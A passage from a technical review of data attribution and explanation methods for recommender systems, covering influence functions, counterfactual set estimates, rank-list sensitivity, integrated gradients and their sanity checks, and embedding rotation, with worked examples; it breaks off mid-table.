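Exact unrolling needs the parameters and the curvature at every training step. Approximate unrolling divides the training run into a few stretches and uses average values for each. This saves a lot of memory and computation but still requires checkpoints.

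### The debate in 2026

Researchers now largely accept that influence estimates for deep networks don't reliably predict the results of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF interpretation and the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the resulting estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF rather than an approximation to something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

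"Exact" here refers to the derivative. A full deletion can still differ from it, as the −0.117 and −0.14 above show.

Researchers differ on what to compare influence estimates with. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups, uses the PBRF instead of the original training objective, while others still retrain from scratch. Retraining seems the better test for recommender explanations. Agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation worked, but a user or auditor would usually want to know what the retrained recommender would do.

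### Removing several interactions at once

ACCENT estimates the effect of removing a set of interactions by adding up their individual influences. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate becomes less accurate as the set grows, but they expect little harm because their sets are small. They also measured the error by retraining.

| Model | Typical error of the set estimates | Standard deviation of the true effects | Error ÷ standard deviation |
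|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| RCF | 1.17 | About 3.7 | 0.32 |

The error is the root mean square of the differences between estimated and true effects. Always guessing the average true effect would give an error equal to the standard deviation of the true effects. ACCENT's estimates for NCF were slightly worse than that. Tran and colleagues call the set estimates adequate, which is fair for RCF but overstates their accuracy for NCF.

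The NCF estimates were still informative, with a correlation of 0.77 with the actual drops in score. If that figure describes the same estimates, correcting their scale and average would reduce the error to about 0.22. But ACCENT needs the right scale because it stops adding interactions once their estimated effects add up to more than the score gap. Tran and colleagues blame the estimation errors for ACCENT's success rate of about 57% on NCF.

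The ACCENT paper mentions two causes of error. FIA moves only the embeddings of the user and the item, and the estimated total effect of a set of interactions is sometimes too high, which makes ACCENT stop early. ACCENT probably makes the overestimate worse by always choosing the interactions with the highest estimates. If ten interactions have the same true effect and their estimates differ only by chance, the three highest estimates will tend to add up to more than the true total for those three.

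Overlap between interactions, like that between A and B in the worked example, causes the opposite error. An algorithm that adds up their separate influences would keep deleting interactions after it had deleted enough. Bae and colleagues found the same weakness in a neural network, where the linearization error rose sharply as they removed a larger share of the data.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score whole sets instead. Their measure, information loss, is how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when the set is missing. They treat the trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which gives every prediction a variance v. The information loss is then

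½ ln(v without the set / v with all the data).

They also propose information gain, which compares having only the set with having no data at all.

The worked example is already linear, so we can compute both. Suppose each coordinate has prior variance 1 and the noise variance is 1, which matches the ridge penalty. The variance of X's score is then 1/(4 + 1 + 1) = 1/6. It rises to 1/2 without A, to 1/5 without B and to 1 without either.

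| Set | Information loss | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The loss for the pair is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 0.64, because each item can partly substitute for the other. Information gain follows the opposite pattern, since B adds 0.35 alone but only 0.09 once A is in the set. Choosing items one at a time by their added gain therefore favours variety over near-duplicates, and it always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain for a set of that size. An additive method can score two near-identical films highly and so repeat the same reason in a short explanation.

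These scores can't replace ACCENT's estimates. The variance doesn't depend on the ratings, so A gets most of the credit for X even though refitting without A leaves X's score unchanged. The scores also have no sign, so they don't distinguish an interaction that raised an item from one that lowered it.

Tailor and colleagues tested their Bayesian method on images and text but not on recommenders. In one test, they planted small patterns and false labels in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then tried to find the 50 planted images responsible for each induced mistake. Using information loss, their method found all of them, while an influence function found 6%. A simple comparison of features from the network's last hidden layer found 98.5%, so most of the improvement over the influence function didn't require the Bayesian method.

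They also removed selected training examples, retrained from scratch and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. Their methods clearly did best on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but on CIFAR-10 the closest competitor did nearly as well. On a text task, an influence function tended to do better when the set of removed examples was small, and recommender explanations need small sets.

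### One interaction and everyone's recommendations

FIA assumes that an interaction has no effect on a score unless it involves the same user or the same item. But Oh et al. (2022) found in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* that changing one random training interaction altered every user's ranked list. They deleted, inserted or replaced a single interaction, retrained the model and compared every list before and after. Their four datasets, from LastFM, Foursquare, Wikipedia and Reddit, ranged from 134,489 to 1,293,103 interactions.

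They tested four sequence models. LSTM is a standard recurrent network, which reads a history one item at a time. TiSASRec extends SASRec by using the time between events. JODIE updates user and item embeddings with two recurrent networks. LatentCross is a recurrent model with extra inputs such as time gaps.

Their main measure is rank-biased overlap (RBO). For two lists A and B, let A_d and B_d be their first d items. Then

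RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) |A_d ∩ B_d| / d.

The fraction is the share of the first d items that the lists have in common, and p controls how quickly the weight falls with depth. Oh and colleagues give 0.9 as the recommended value. At that value, two identical long lists score almost exactly 1. Swapping the first two items in one list changes only the overlap at depth 1 and lowers the score by 0.1.

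The table gives average RBO on Foursquare, where lower values mean larger changes. CASPER is their method for finding a particularly disruptive interaction.

| Model | Delete a random interaction | Delete TracIn's choice | Delete CASPER's choice | Replace a random item | Replace CASPER's choice with an unpopular item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.780 | 0.762 |
| TiSASRec | 0.912 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.914 | 0.847 |
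| JODIE | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.941 | 0.523 |
| LatentCross | 0.934 | 0.963 | 0.666 | 0.949 | 0.519 |

Across all four datasets, most scores for random deletions were between 0.75 and 0.95, and some were below 0.6. Accuracy barely changed, with the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the item the user chose next) moving by at most 0.0009. Training rewards a model for ranking that item high but hardly constrains the order of the others, so many different orders are equally accurate.

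It is unclear how much instability these RBO scores indicate. Oh and colleagues say that randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, but with p = 0.9 the formula gives about 10 divided by the number of items, or 0.002 for Foursquare's 5,597 places. An unweighted average over all depths would give 0.5, but most of those depths are far below anything a user sees. The scores are therefore safer for comparing rows and columns than for judging how different a user's top ten would look. Oh and colleagues also compared top-ten lists directly and found similar instability.

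CASPER builds a graph with one node for each training interaction. It draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next interaction and another to the next interaction with the same item. It then counts the later interactions reachable from each node and perturbs the interaction with the highest count. It needs no gradients and no access to the model's parameters.

An early change should have more effect because it has more training steps in which to spread. For LatentCross, deleting a random user's first interaction gave an RBO of 0.856, compared with 0.961 for a random user's last interaction. CASPER had much less effect on LSTM and TiSASRec, which Oh and colleagues limited to each user's latest 50 interactions. An interaction can also matter for accuracy without being the one that most disturbs the rankings. Perturbing the interaction that TracIn ranked as most important for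 reducing the loss changed LatentCross's and JODIE's lists less than perturbing a random one did.

### Data influence or an unstable training run?

Oh and colleagues fixed the random seed and the starting parameters, so two runs on unchanged data gave identical results. When they changed a single interaction, every difference they found therefore started with that change. This doesn't show whether the information in the interaction mattered or whether any small disturbance would have had the same effect.

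Deleting a training row to measure its influence can also shift later rows between batches, which may distort the estimate. Some of these models train on interactions in time order, with a fixed number per batch. If each batch holds 1,000 rows, deleting row 500 moves row 1,001 into the first batch, row 2,001 into the second, and so on. Oh and colleagues list controls for seeds and starting parameters but not for batch boundaries. Even with a fixed seed, later rows may get different random draws once a row is missing.

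Replacing an item keeps the number of rows the same, so it partly tests whether shifted batches explain the changes in the lists. Replacement also changed the lists, so shifted batches can't be the whole explanation. For LatentCross, replacing an item in a first interaction still changed the lists much more than replacing one in a last interaction, with an RBO of 0.842 against 0.985. JODIE's lists changed considerably more after a random deletion than after a random replacement. Shifted batches would produce that difference, but deletion and replacement also differ in other ways.

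The results for LSTM suggest an unstable training run. Its RBO was between 0.77 and 0.79 for every deletion Oh and colleagues tried, whether they chose the interaction at random, by date, with TracIn or with CASPER. Almost any change seems to send this model to a different, equally accurate solution. For LatentCross, the choice of interaction clearly matters, but perhaps because of when it enters training rather than what it reveals about a user's taste.

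A useful comparison would be the RBO between two runs on the same data with different seeds. If it were also about 0.78 for the LSTM, the deletion would have changed the rankings no more than a new seed does.

To separate the two explanations, one can train many models with the interaction and many without it, average each item's score within each group, and compare the averages. Differences that depend on the path of a single run cancel out, leaving the interaction's typical effect. Oh and colleagues also repeated their experiments, but they compared lists within each pair of runs and averaged the RBO scores, which estimates the instability more reliably but doesn't remove it.

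Measuring the average effect of deleting an interaction can take hundreds of training runs. Suppose the score gap between two items has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and deleting an interaction changes the gap by 0.01 on average. Reducing the standard error of the estimated change to 0.005 takes 200 runs with the interaction and 200 without it. Testing FIA's claim that unrelated interactions have no effect would take many runs for the same reason. The claim may be nearly true on average even if every retraining reshuffles everyone's list.

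A user sees the output of one trained model, not an average over training runs. If their top item changes from seed to seed, the recommendation is partly due to chance. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes some recent work that therefore studies how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs across runs.

### When recommendations shape the data

All of these tests keep the rest of the log fixed, although a real recommender helps create it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, by Amit Rege, distinguishes two ways to remove the effect of an interaction. Replay keeps the later data unchanged. Recollection keeps only the data up to that interaction and lets the changed model collect the rest again.

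Rege's simplest example has two rounds and two options, which we can treat as two films. The service shows film 1 with probability p and film 2 otherwise. After a click on film 1, it adds η/p to ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of showing film 1. After a click on film 2, it subtracts η/(1 − p) from the log-odds. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to clicks on films the service rarely shows.

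Suppose the probability p of showing film 1 starts at 1/4 and viewers always click on what they see. The service shows film 1 and gets a click. With η = (ln 3)/4 in this round, p rises to 1/2. In the second round, η is 1.5. If the service ignores the first click, p stays at 1/4 until the second round. The table gives the final value of p.

| Film shown in round two | Final p, learning from the first click | Final p, ignoring it |
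|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Film 2 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

Replay compares the two columns while keeping the second film the same. Each film has a probability of 1/2 in the original run, so ignoring the first click raises the final p by 0.018 on average. The click appears to have hurt film 1 because a model that starts the second round at 1/4 gives extra weight to another click on film 1.

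Collecting the data again also changes which film the service shows. With the first click, the average final p is 0.5. Without it, the service shows film 1 only a quarter of the time, and the average is 0.25 × 0.993 + 0.75 × 0.043 = 0.281. Ignoring the click lowers the average final p by 0.219, so the click helped film 1 considerably.

The two answers differ by the effect of the new data. Showing film 1 less often lowers the average by 0.25 × (0.993 − 0.043), or 0.237, which outweighs the 0.018 from replay. Rege proves that a general version of this split holds for small changes in an interaction's weight, and that replay and recollection can have opposite signs.

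The example depends on a very large update in the second round. Rege also proves that the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate when updates are small and no option has a probability close to 0 or 1. Replay may therefore be good enough for one click on a popular film, but it is riskier for a new film with few clicks, because one early click can decide whether the service shows it again.

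Replay generally can't recover the recollected answer, because it doesn't show how the later data would change under a different model. But if the model affects the data only by choosing what to show, and the service knows the probability of each choice, the service can reweight the existing log. In the example, the changed model shows film 1 half as often and film 2 one and a half times as often. Weighting the logged outcomes accordingly gives ½ × (0.5 × 0.993 + 1.5 × 0.043) = 0.281, which is the right answer.

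Reweighting doesn't work for many recommenders because it requires the original service to have had some chance of showing whatever the changed one would show. A service that always displays its ten highest-scoring items gives every other item a probability of zero. To use reweighting, it would have to show some items at random and record their probabilities. Reweighting can still work when users' tastes change, as long as those changes depend on what people saw and clicked and not directly on the model's parameters.

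## Gradient attribution to history items and their embeddings

Gradient attribution differentiates a score with respect to the model's input, here the user's history, and keeps the parameters fixed. An influence function differentiates the score with respect to the weight of a training example. Gradient attribution therefore estimates the effect of masking history items, not of removing them and refitting the model, and it needs no Hessian or retraining. Like masking, it works only on recommenders that take the history as input.

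### Gradients and saturation

The history can be written as a row x of zeros and ones, and F(x) is the score of one candidate item. The derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes as xᵢ changes from its current value. If F is linear, the derivative for a watched item equals the drop in score when we mask that item.

The derivative describes how a neural network's score changes only near the current input, where the score may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this saturation with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

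Recommenders that squeeze their scores into the range from 0 to 1 have a similar problem. Suppose one film raises a candidate's raw score from 0 to 6. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts those raw scores to 0.5 and 0.998, so the film adds 0.498. But multiplying the derivative at 6 by the change in raw score gives only 0.015. Developers can avoid this by attributing the raw score, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

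Hidden layers saturate too, and that is harder to avoid. Suppose a hidden unit responds to an interest in animation and computes min(1, a + b), where a is 1 if the user has watched one animated film, b is 1 if they have watched another, and each is 0 otherwise. For a user who has watched both, a + b is 2, so both derivatives are zero. This matches the effect of masking one film, because the other keeps the unit at 1. But masking both lowers the unit to 0, and the derivatives don't reflect that change.

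### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects derivatives along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a reference input x′, which papers usually call the baseline, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

r(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1.

By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate

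dF/dt = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ, evaluated at r(t).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term per item, and each term is that item's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (r(t)) dt.

The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the score and the reference input's score, a property called completeness. In the animation example with an empty history as the reference, a + b equals 2t. The unit rises until t = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, so each derivative is 1 for half the path. Each film therefore gets 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the full change from 0 to 1.

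In the earlier worked example, the frozen encoder gave candidate X the score (2a + b)/6. The derivatives with respect to a and b are 2/6 and 1/6 everywhere on the path. With an empty reference, A gets 0.333, B gets 0.167 and C gets nothing, which adds up to X's score of 0.5. These attributions equal the masking effects because the frozen encoder is linear, but they differ from the effects of refitting, where removing A changed nothing.

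The method also applies to the gap between two candidates' scores. Candidate Y's score of 0.41 comes entirely from C, so the attributions for X's score minus Y's are 0.333 for A, 0.167 for B and −0.41 for C, which add up to the gap of 0.09.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at evenly spaced points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is inaccurate. This check catches numerical errors but not a badly chosen reference.

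The straight line is also a choice, since attributions along any smooth path add up correctly. If the path in the animation example switched on the first film before the second, the first would get all the credit. The straight line is the only single path that always treats two inputs equally when they have equal values and play the same role. Shapley values, which average over every order of switching the inputs on, also treat such inputs equally but can give different answers. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective.

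*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several different sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for the method, but that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance.

### From embedding coordinates to items

The path passes through histories with fractional clicks, such as 0.3 of a click, which no user has. An autoencoder can take these fractions directly in its input row. A sequence model looks up each item by its ID, and there is no meaningful ID between two others, so the path runs through embedding space instead, scaling every history item's vector from zero to its full length.

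The result is one number for each coordinate of each vector. Adding the numbers for item j gives its attribution:

IG(j) = Σ_d e_jd ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂e_jd dt,

where e_jd is coordinate d of the item's vector and the derivative is evaluated along the path. The sum over all items still equals the score difference. If the model uses a history entry only to multiply the item's embedding, the two kinds of path coincide, because 0.3 of a click means 0.3 of the vector. In the worked example, A's first coordinate gets 2/6 and its second gets nothing, so A's total is again 0.333.

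Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Retrievable Domain-Sensitive Feature Memory for Multi-Domain Recommendation*, add up coordinates in this way for an advertising recommender at Huawei. They compute attributions for whole input fields, such as the site or the user's province, using a zero vector as the reference. They found that two models relied little on the four fields whose distributions differed most between business areas, and designed a new component to make better use of such fields.

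Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, take the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate values instead. This discards the sign. An item with coordinate values of 0.3 and −0.3 contributes nothing in total but gets an attribution of 0.42, and an item that lowers the score can appear to be one of those that raise it most. The attributions also no longer sum to the score difference. This method is defensible for measuring how strongly an item matters in either direction, but it doesn't fit the benchmark's own definition, under which a negative attribution means that an interaction lowers the prediction.

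A third way of combining the numbers suits a recommender whose input doesn't list items separately. *I know why you like this movie* (Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the Efficient Manifold Density Estimator (EMDE), which sorts similar items into buckets and takes as input only a combined record of the buckets in a user's history. Integrated gradients assigns credit to the buckets, and an item's attribution is the average credit of the buckets it falls into. This attribution is approximate because two films in the same bucket share its credit.

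Rychalska and colleagues trained EMDE on MovieLens 20M with five kinds of input: liked films, disliked films, casts, plot descriptions and posters. The film whose poster had the most influence was never the film whose rating had the most influence. For plots and casts, the top film matched the top film by rating about 10% of the time. Will Smith strongly influenced recommendations of *Gladiator*, in which he doesn't appear, while its star Russell Crowe did not. They suggest this may reflect how viewers choose films. It might equally be an artefact of averaging over buckets, and they report no masking test that could distinguish these explanations.

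### Choosing the reference input

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input and the reference agree. An empty reference therefore assigns zero attribution to every item the user hasn't interacted with, no matter how much the item's absence affects the network's output.

Suppose the encoder in the worked example also read a fourth item, D, which would lower X's score by 0.1 if the user had watched it. The table compares an empty reference with the history of another user who watched A and D.

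| Reference history | A | B | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.167 | 0.1 | 0.267 |

With the second reference, D gets positive credit because not having watched it raises X's score. A no longer gets any credit because both users watched it. Both rows are correct. The first shows why X scores higher for this user than for someone with no history, and the second shows why it scores higher than for the other user.

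Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has a score near zero. For text models they use a zero vector, which doesn't correspond to a real word but works because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. An empty history contains no signal about the user, but its score may be far from zero, since a recommender can still rate popular items highly for a new user. If a blockbuster scores 0.4 for an empty history and 0.5 for the user's actual history, the attributions explain only the 0.1 difference. The other 0.4 comes from the film's general popularity, which can't be attributed to any history item.

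### SPINRec

Barkan and colleagues argue that an empty reference suits recommenders poorly, because modern models learn from both the items users have interacted with and the items they haven't. Their method, SPINRec (Stochastic Path Integration for Neural Recommender Explanations), uses real histories as references and has four steps.

1. Sample the histories of κ other users.
2. For each sampled history, compute integrated gradients along the straight line from it to the user's own history. This gives κ different maps of attributions.
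3. Score each map on a chosen fidelity measure, for instance by masking the items it ranks highest and recording how far the candidate's score falls.
4. Return the map that does best.

The average of the maps can compete as an extra candidate. That average is an existing method called expected gradients.

In a test with NCF on MovieLens 1M, sampling more than about ten histories added little benefit. Ten paths of 20 points each need 200 gradient computations for one recommendation, and the masking in step 3 usually takes even more. The computations are independent, so they can run in parallel.

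SPINRec generally did better than plain path integration in masking tests. Barkan and colleagues credit the signal from missing items, but that can't be the direct reason, because masking an item the user never watched changes nothing. Any gain must come from ranking the watched items differently, either because the new path crosses other parts of the network or because SPINRec picks the best of several maps. SPINRec also has an advantage because it picks that map with one masking measure and is then evaluated with similar ones. Choosing the best of ten random variations of plain integrated gradients would show how large that advantage is.

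If a score is linear in the history, an empty reference already gives the exact effect of masking each item. SPINRec's sampled references can only replace some of those effects with zeros, so the method can help more with nonlinear models. Barkan and colleagues report larger gains for the autoencoder and NCF than for matrix factorization, which is consistent with this.

The selection also makes the result harder to explain to a user, because the attributions add up to the difference between that user's score and another user's, and the other user may change from one recommendation to the next.

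Rychalska and colleagues applied integrated gradients to EMDE in 2020, and Zhao and colleagues applied them to Huawei's advertising models in 2024. Barkan and colleagues' later claim that SPINRec is the first adaptation of path integration to recommender systems is therefore wrong as stated. However, the way SPINRec samples other users' histories and then selects for fidelity may well be new to recommenders.

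### Shortening histories by attribution

If integrated gradients finds the clicks that matter, a recommender should be able to drop the others. In their study of history distillation, Pandey and colleagues at the US bank Capital One tested this on four sequence models: SASRec, BERT4Rec, Mamba and LONGER. BERT4Rec is a transformer like SASRec, but it represents each item using later items as well as earlier ones. Mamba keeps a running summary of the sequence, and LONGER is designed for very long histories.

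They trained each model on full histories and froze it. For each test history, they attributed the score of the model's top item to the positions in the history, with 20 points on the path and zero embeddings as the reference. They then kept the K positions with the highest attributions, in their original order, and ran the frozen model on the shorter history. For comparison, they kept the K most recent items or K random ones.

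The data came from MovieLens and from KuaiRand, a record of short-video viewing. Each result is the model's NDCG at a given K divided by its NDCG for the full history, averaged over all lengths. A result above 1 means that shortening the history helped on average. Each cell gives the result for integrated gradients, then for keeping recent items, and the column headings give the full history length.

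| Model | KuaiRand, 500 | KuaiRand, 1,000 | MovieLens 10M, 500 | MovieLens 1M, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 1.175 / 0.943 | 1.10 / 0.992 | 0.976 / 1.003 | 0.961 / 0.969 |
| BERT4Rec | 1.36 / 1.06 | 1.49 / 1.14 | 0.903 / 0.884 | 0.851 / 0.873 |
| Mamba | 1.27 / 0.96 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 0.985 / 0.983 | 0.954 / 0.966 |
| LONGER | 1.03 / 0.83 | 1.09 / 0.84 | 0.796 / 0.783 | 0.774 / 0.845 |

Integrated gradients beat recency, a rule that keeps the latest history items, in all eight KuaiRand comparisons but scored lower in all four on MovieLens 1M. For SASRec on MovieLens 1M, the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so that result is effectively a tie. Recency is hard to improve on for MovieLens because the next film a user rates depends heavily on the last few. The short-video viewing in KuaiRand is more fragmented, so useful clicks can lie further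 back.

Attribution helped more when the histories contained errors. Pandey and colleagues replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the items in the test histories with random ones and recomputed the attributions. On average, integrated gradients then did 37% better than recency. When they put the random items among the most recent clicks, its result was nearly twice as high.

The KuaiRand gains are small in absolute terms. The models had to rank more than a million videos, and SASRec's best NDCG was 0.0037 with integrated gradients and 0.0022 with recency. Keeping random items also raised BERT4Rec's average ratio above 1, to 1.10 and 1.15, so part of its improvement comes from shortening the history, regardless of which items are kept. The test also measures only whether a shorter history predicts the user's next real choice. If the model's top recommendation is poor, a click could be essential to it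 without helping to predict that choice.

Computing the attributions takes far more work than serving a recommendation. For SASRec on the shorter KuaiRand histories, it took about 39 billion arithmetic operations per history. Each request then took about 0.30 billion, compared with 0.57 billion for recency at its best length, so a user would have to make about 140 requests before the reduction offset the initial computation. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at a few random points between the input and random references, performed almost as well on these data. It needed only 4.2 billion operations, which would be offset after about 16 requests.

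### Does the attribution depend on what the model learned?

An attribution can look sensible without reflecting anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this, using image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the attributions before and after. The second trains the same network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its attributions with those of a properly trained network. If the attributions hardly change, they can't help debug the model.

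Plain gradients passed both tests. The attributions from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed even when all the weights were random.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs when they compared the maps. When they ignored signs, the maps from trained and randomized networks remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with signs kept fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, so the input's pattern stays visible in the map whatever the weights are. The effect was strongest for sparse inputs, such as handwritten digits on an empty background.

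User histories are much sparser than digit images. Suppose a user has watched 100 of the 3,706 films in MovieLens 1M, and two models give those 100 films unrelated attributions. The rank correlation between the models' absolute attributions across the whole catalogue is still above 0.999, because with an empty reference the other 3,606 films get zero in both. A randomization test for recommenders should therefore compare only the films in the history.

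SASRec, a sequence model, reads the user's vector from the last position and has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Even an untrained network may therefore favour the latest click. Without comparing the trained model to one with randomized weights, a developer can't tell how much of an apparent preference for recent items comes from training.

Passing the tests shows only that an attribution depends on the weights or the labels. A method that computed the correct attributions but assigned them to the wrong items would also pass. Failing is less conclusive than it first appeared, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. It used specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good attribution had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation also passed on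 these tasks.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to models that locate objects in images, but nobody seems to have published a version for recommenders. The benchmark by Pandey and colleagues covers ten attribution methods and measures the effects of masking, input noise and item popularity, but it doesn't include a randomized model. Running the test on SASRec would take little work because it needs only new random weights and the same attribution code.

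### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make an attribution uninformative. Their theorem covers integrated gradients, Shapley values and every other method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function.

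The theorem concerns how the output responds when one input changes slightly from its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. If the class of models is flexible enough, no rule for choosing between two possible answers from the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal F(x) − F(x′), whether F is rising or falling at x. The proof extends this to many inputs by showing that a model can combine any behaviour near x with any attribution value. It constructs such a model by bending the function somewhere between the reference x′ and x. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near x and have the same attribution.

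The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient gives the correct answer if the change is small enough. But the problem also arises in ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, and found the true answers by varying one input at a time. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on simple tables, but every method was near chance on images.

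The theorem doesn't directly cover masking in a binary history. It assumes that an input can take many values and that the reference lies outside the range of changes being considered. A history entry is either 1 or 0, and masking changes it from 1 to 0, its value in the empty reference. The theorem does apply to small changes in an embedding, but users don't ask about those.

A weaker version of the problem remains even with binary histories. The table gives three possible formulas for a score that depends on two films. The user has watched both films, and the reference is an empty history.

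| Score | Gradient for A | Integrated gradients for A | Fall if A is masked | Fall if both are masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives each film 0.5 in every row, although masking A removes half the score, none of it or all of it, depending on the row. The 0.5 is a fair share of the total and doesn't predict what happens if the user deletes one film. The plain gradient happens to match the effect of masking A in all three rows, but the two films' gradients add up to 1, 0 and 2, so they misstate the effect of masking both films in the second and third rows.

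Bilodeau and colleagues included no recommender in their experiments, so nobody knows how often trained recommenders behave like the second and third rows. The benchmark by Pandey and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They masked groups of history items in a convolutional sequence model, and masking groups with higher integrated gradients caused larger falls in the predicted probability, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.97. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes what can happen in some models, not what happens in most. The correlations also average over many histories, which can hide errors for individual users.

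*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for strongly correlated inputs. If equally good models can rely on different inputs, no full ranking of those inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable from one model to another. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. For example, if the same people watch *The Godfather* and *Goodfellas*, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first film, and the next a model that relies on the second. Averaging attributions over several trained models makes the ranking more stable.

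Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This is often practical for recommenders. Masking each film in a history of 100 takes 100 forward passes, which can run together, and gives the exact effect of hiding each film. Integrated gradients with 20 points takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes regardless of the history's length, so it saves more computation on a history of 1,000 clicks, where one can use it to choose a few dozen clicks to mask directly.

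## Embedding dimensions, layers and attention weights

Integrated gradients credits a history item by adding up the values for all the coordinates of its embedding. Keeping those values separate might show which dimension produced the score. Matrix factorization needs no gradients for this, because the score is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, with one term for each dimension.

### Rotating the embeddings

The user vector in the worked example is (0.5, 0.4). Its score for an item at (1, 1) is 0.9, with 0.5 from the first dimension and 0.4 from the second. Rotating every user and item vector clockwise by 45 degrees changes the user's vector to (0.636, −0.071) and the item's to (1.414, 0). The score is still 0.9, but all of it now comes from the first dimension. Depending on the angle of rotation, the first dimension's contribution can range from −0.003 to 0.903.

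Such a rotation changes no score or vector length, so a training loss that depends only on these is the same for every rotation. Two training runs could therefore produce identical recommendations that trace back to different dimensions.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a related freedom, which is that embeddings can be rescaled without changing the model's scores. Developers often find similar items by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and rescaling can change that cosine. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every user vector and halving that of every item vector leaves all scores the same but lowers the cosine between items (1, 1) and (1, 0) from 0.71 to 0.45. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

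Training allows this rescaling if the penalty applies to the table of predicted scores. The usual penalty in matrix factorization applies to the user and item vectors separately, which rules out rescaling but still allows rotation. This makes cosines unique, because rotation doesn't change them. It doesn't make the credit given to each dimension unique, because rotation changes terms such as p₁q₁, which rescaling leaves unchanged.

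Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, stretching a dimension would break that constraint, provided the items' coordinates vary enough, as they should in any large catalogue. Setting the lengths to 1 after training is too late, because the arbitrary scales have already affected the vectors' directions. The constraint still leaves rotation free, because rotating the vectors doesn't change their lengths.

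To fix the axes, training needs a penalty that changes under rotation. One example is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which is 2 for (1, 1) but 1.41 for the same vector rotated to (1.41, 0).

| Training choice | Can dimensions be rescaled? | Can all vectors be rotated? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the table of predicted scores | Yes | Yes |
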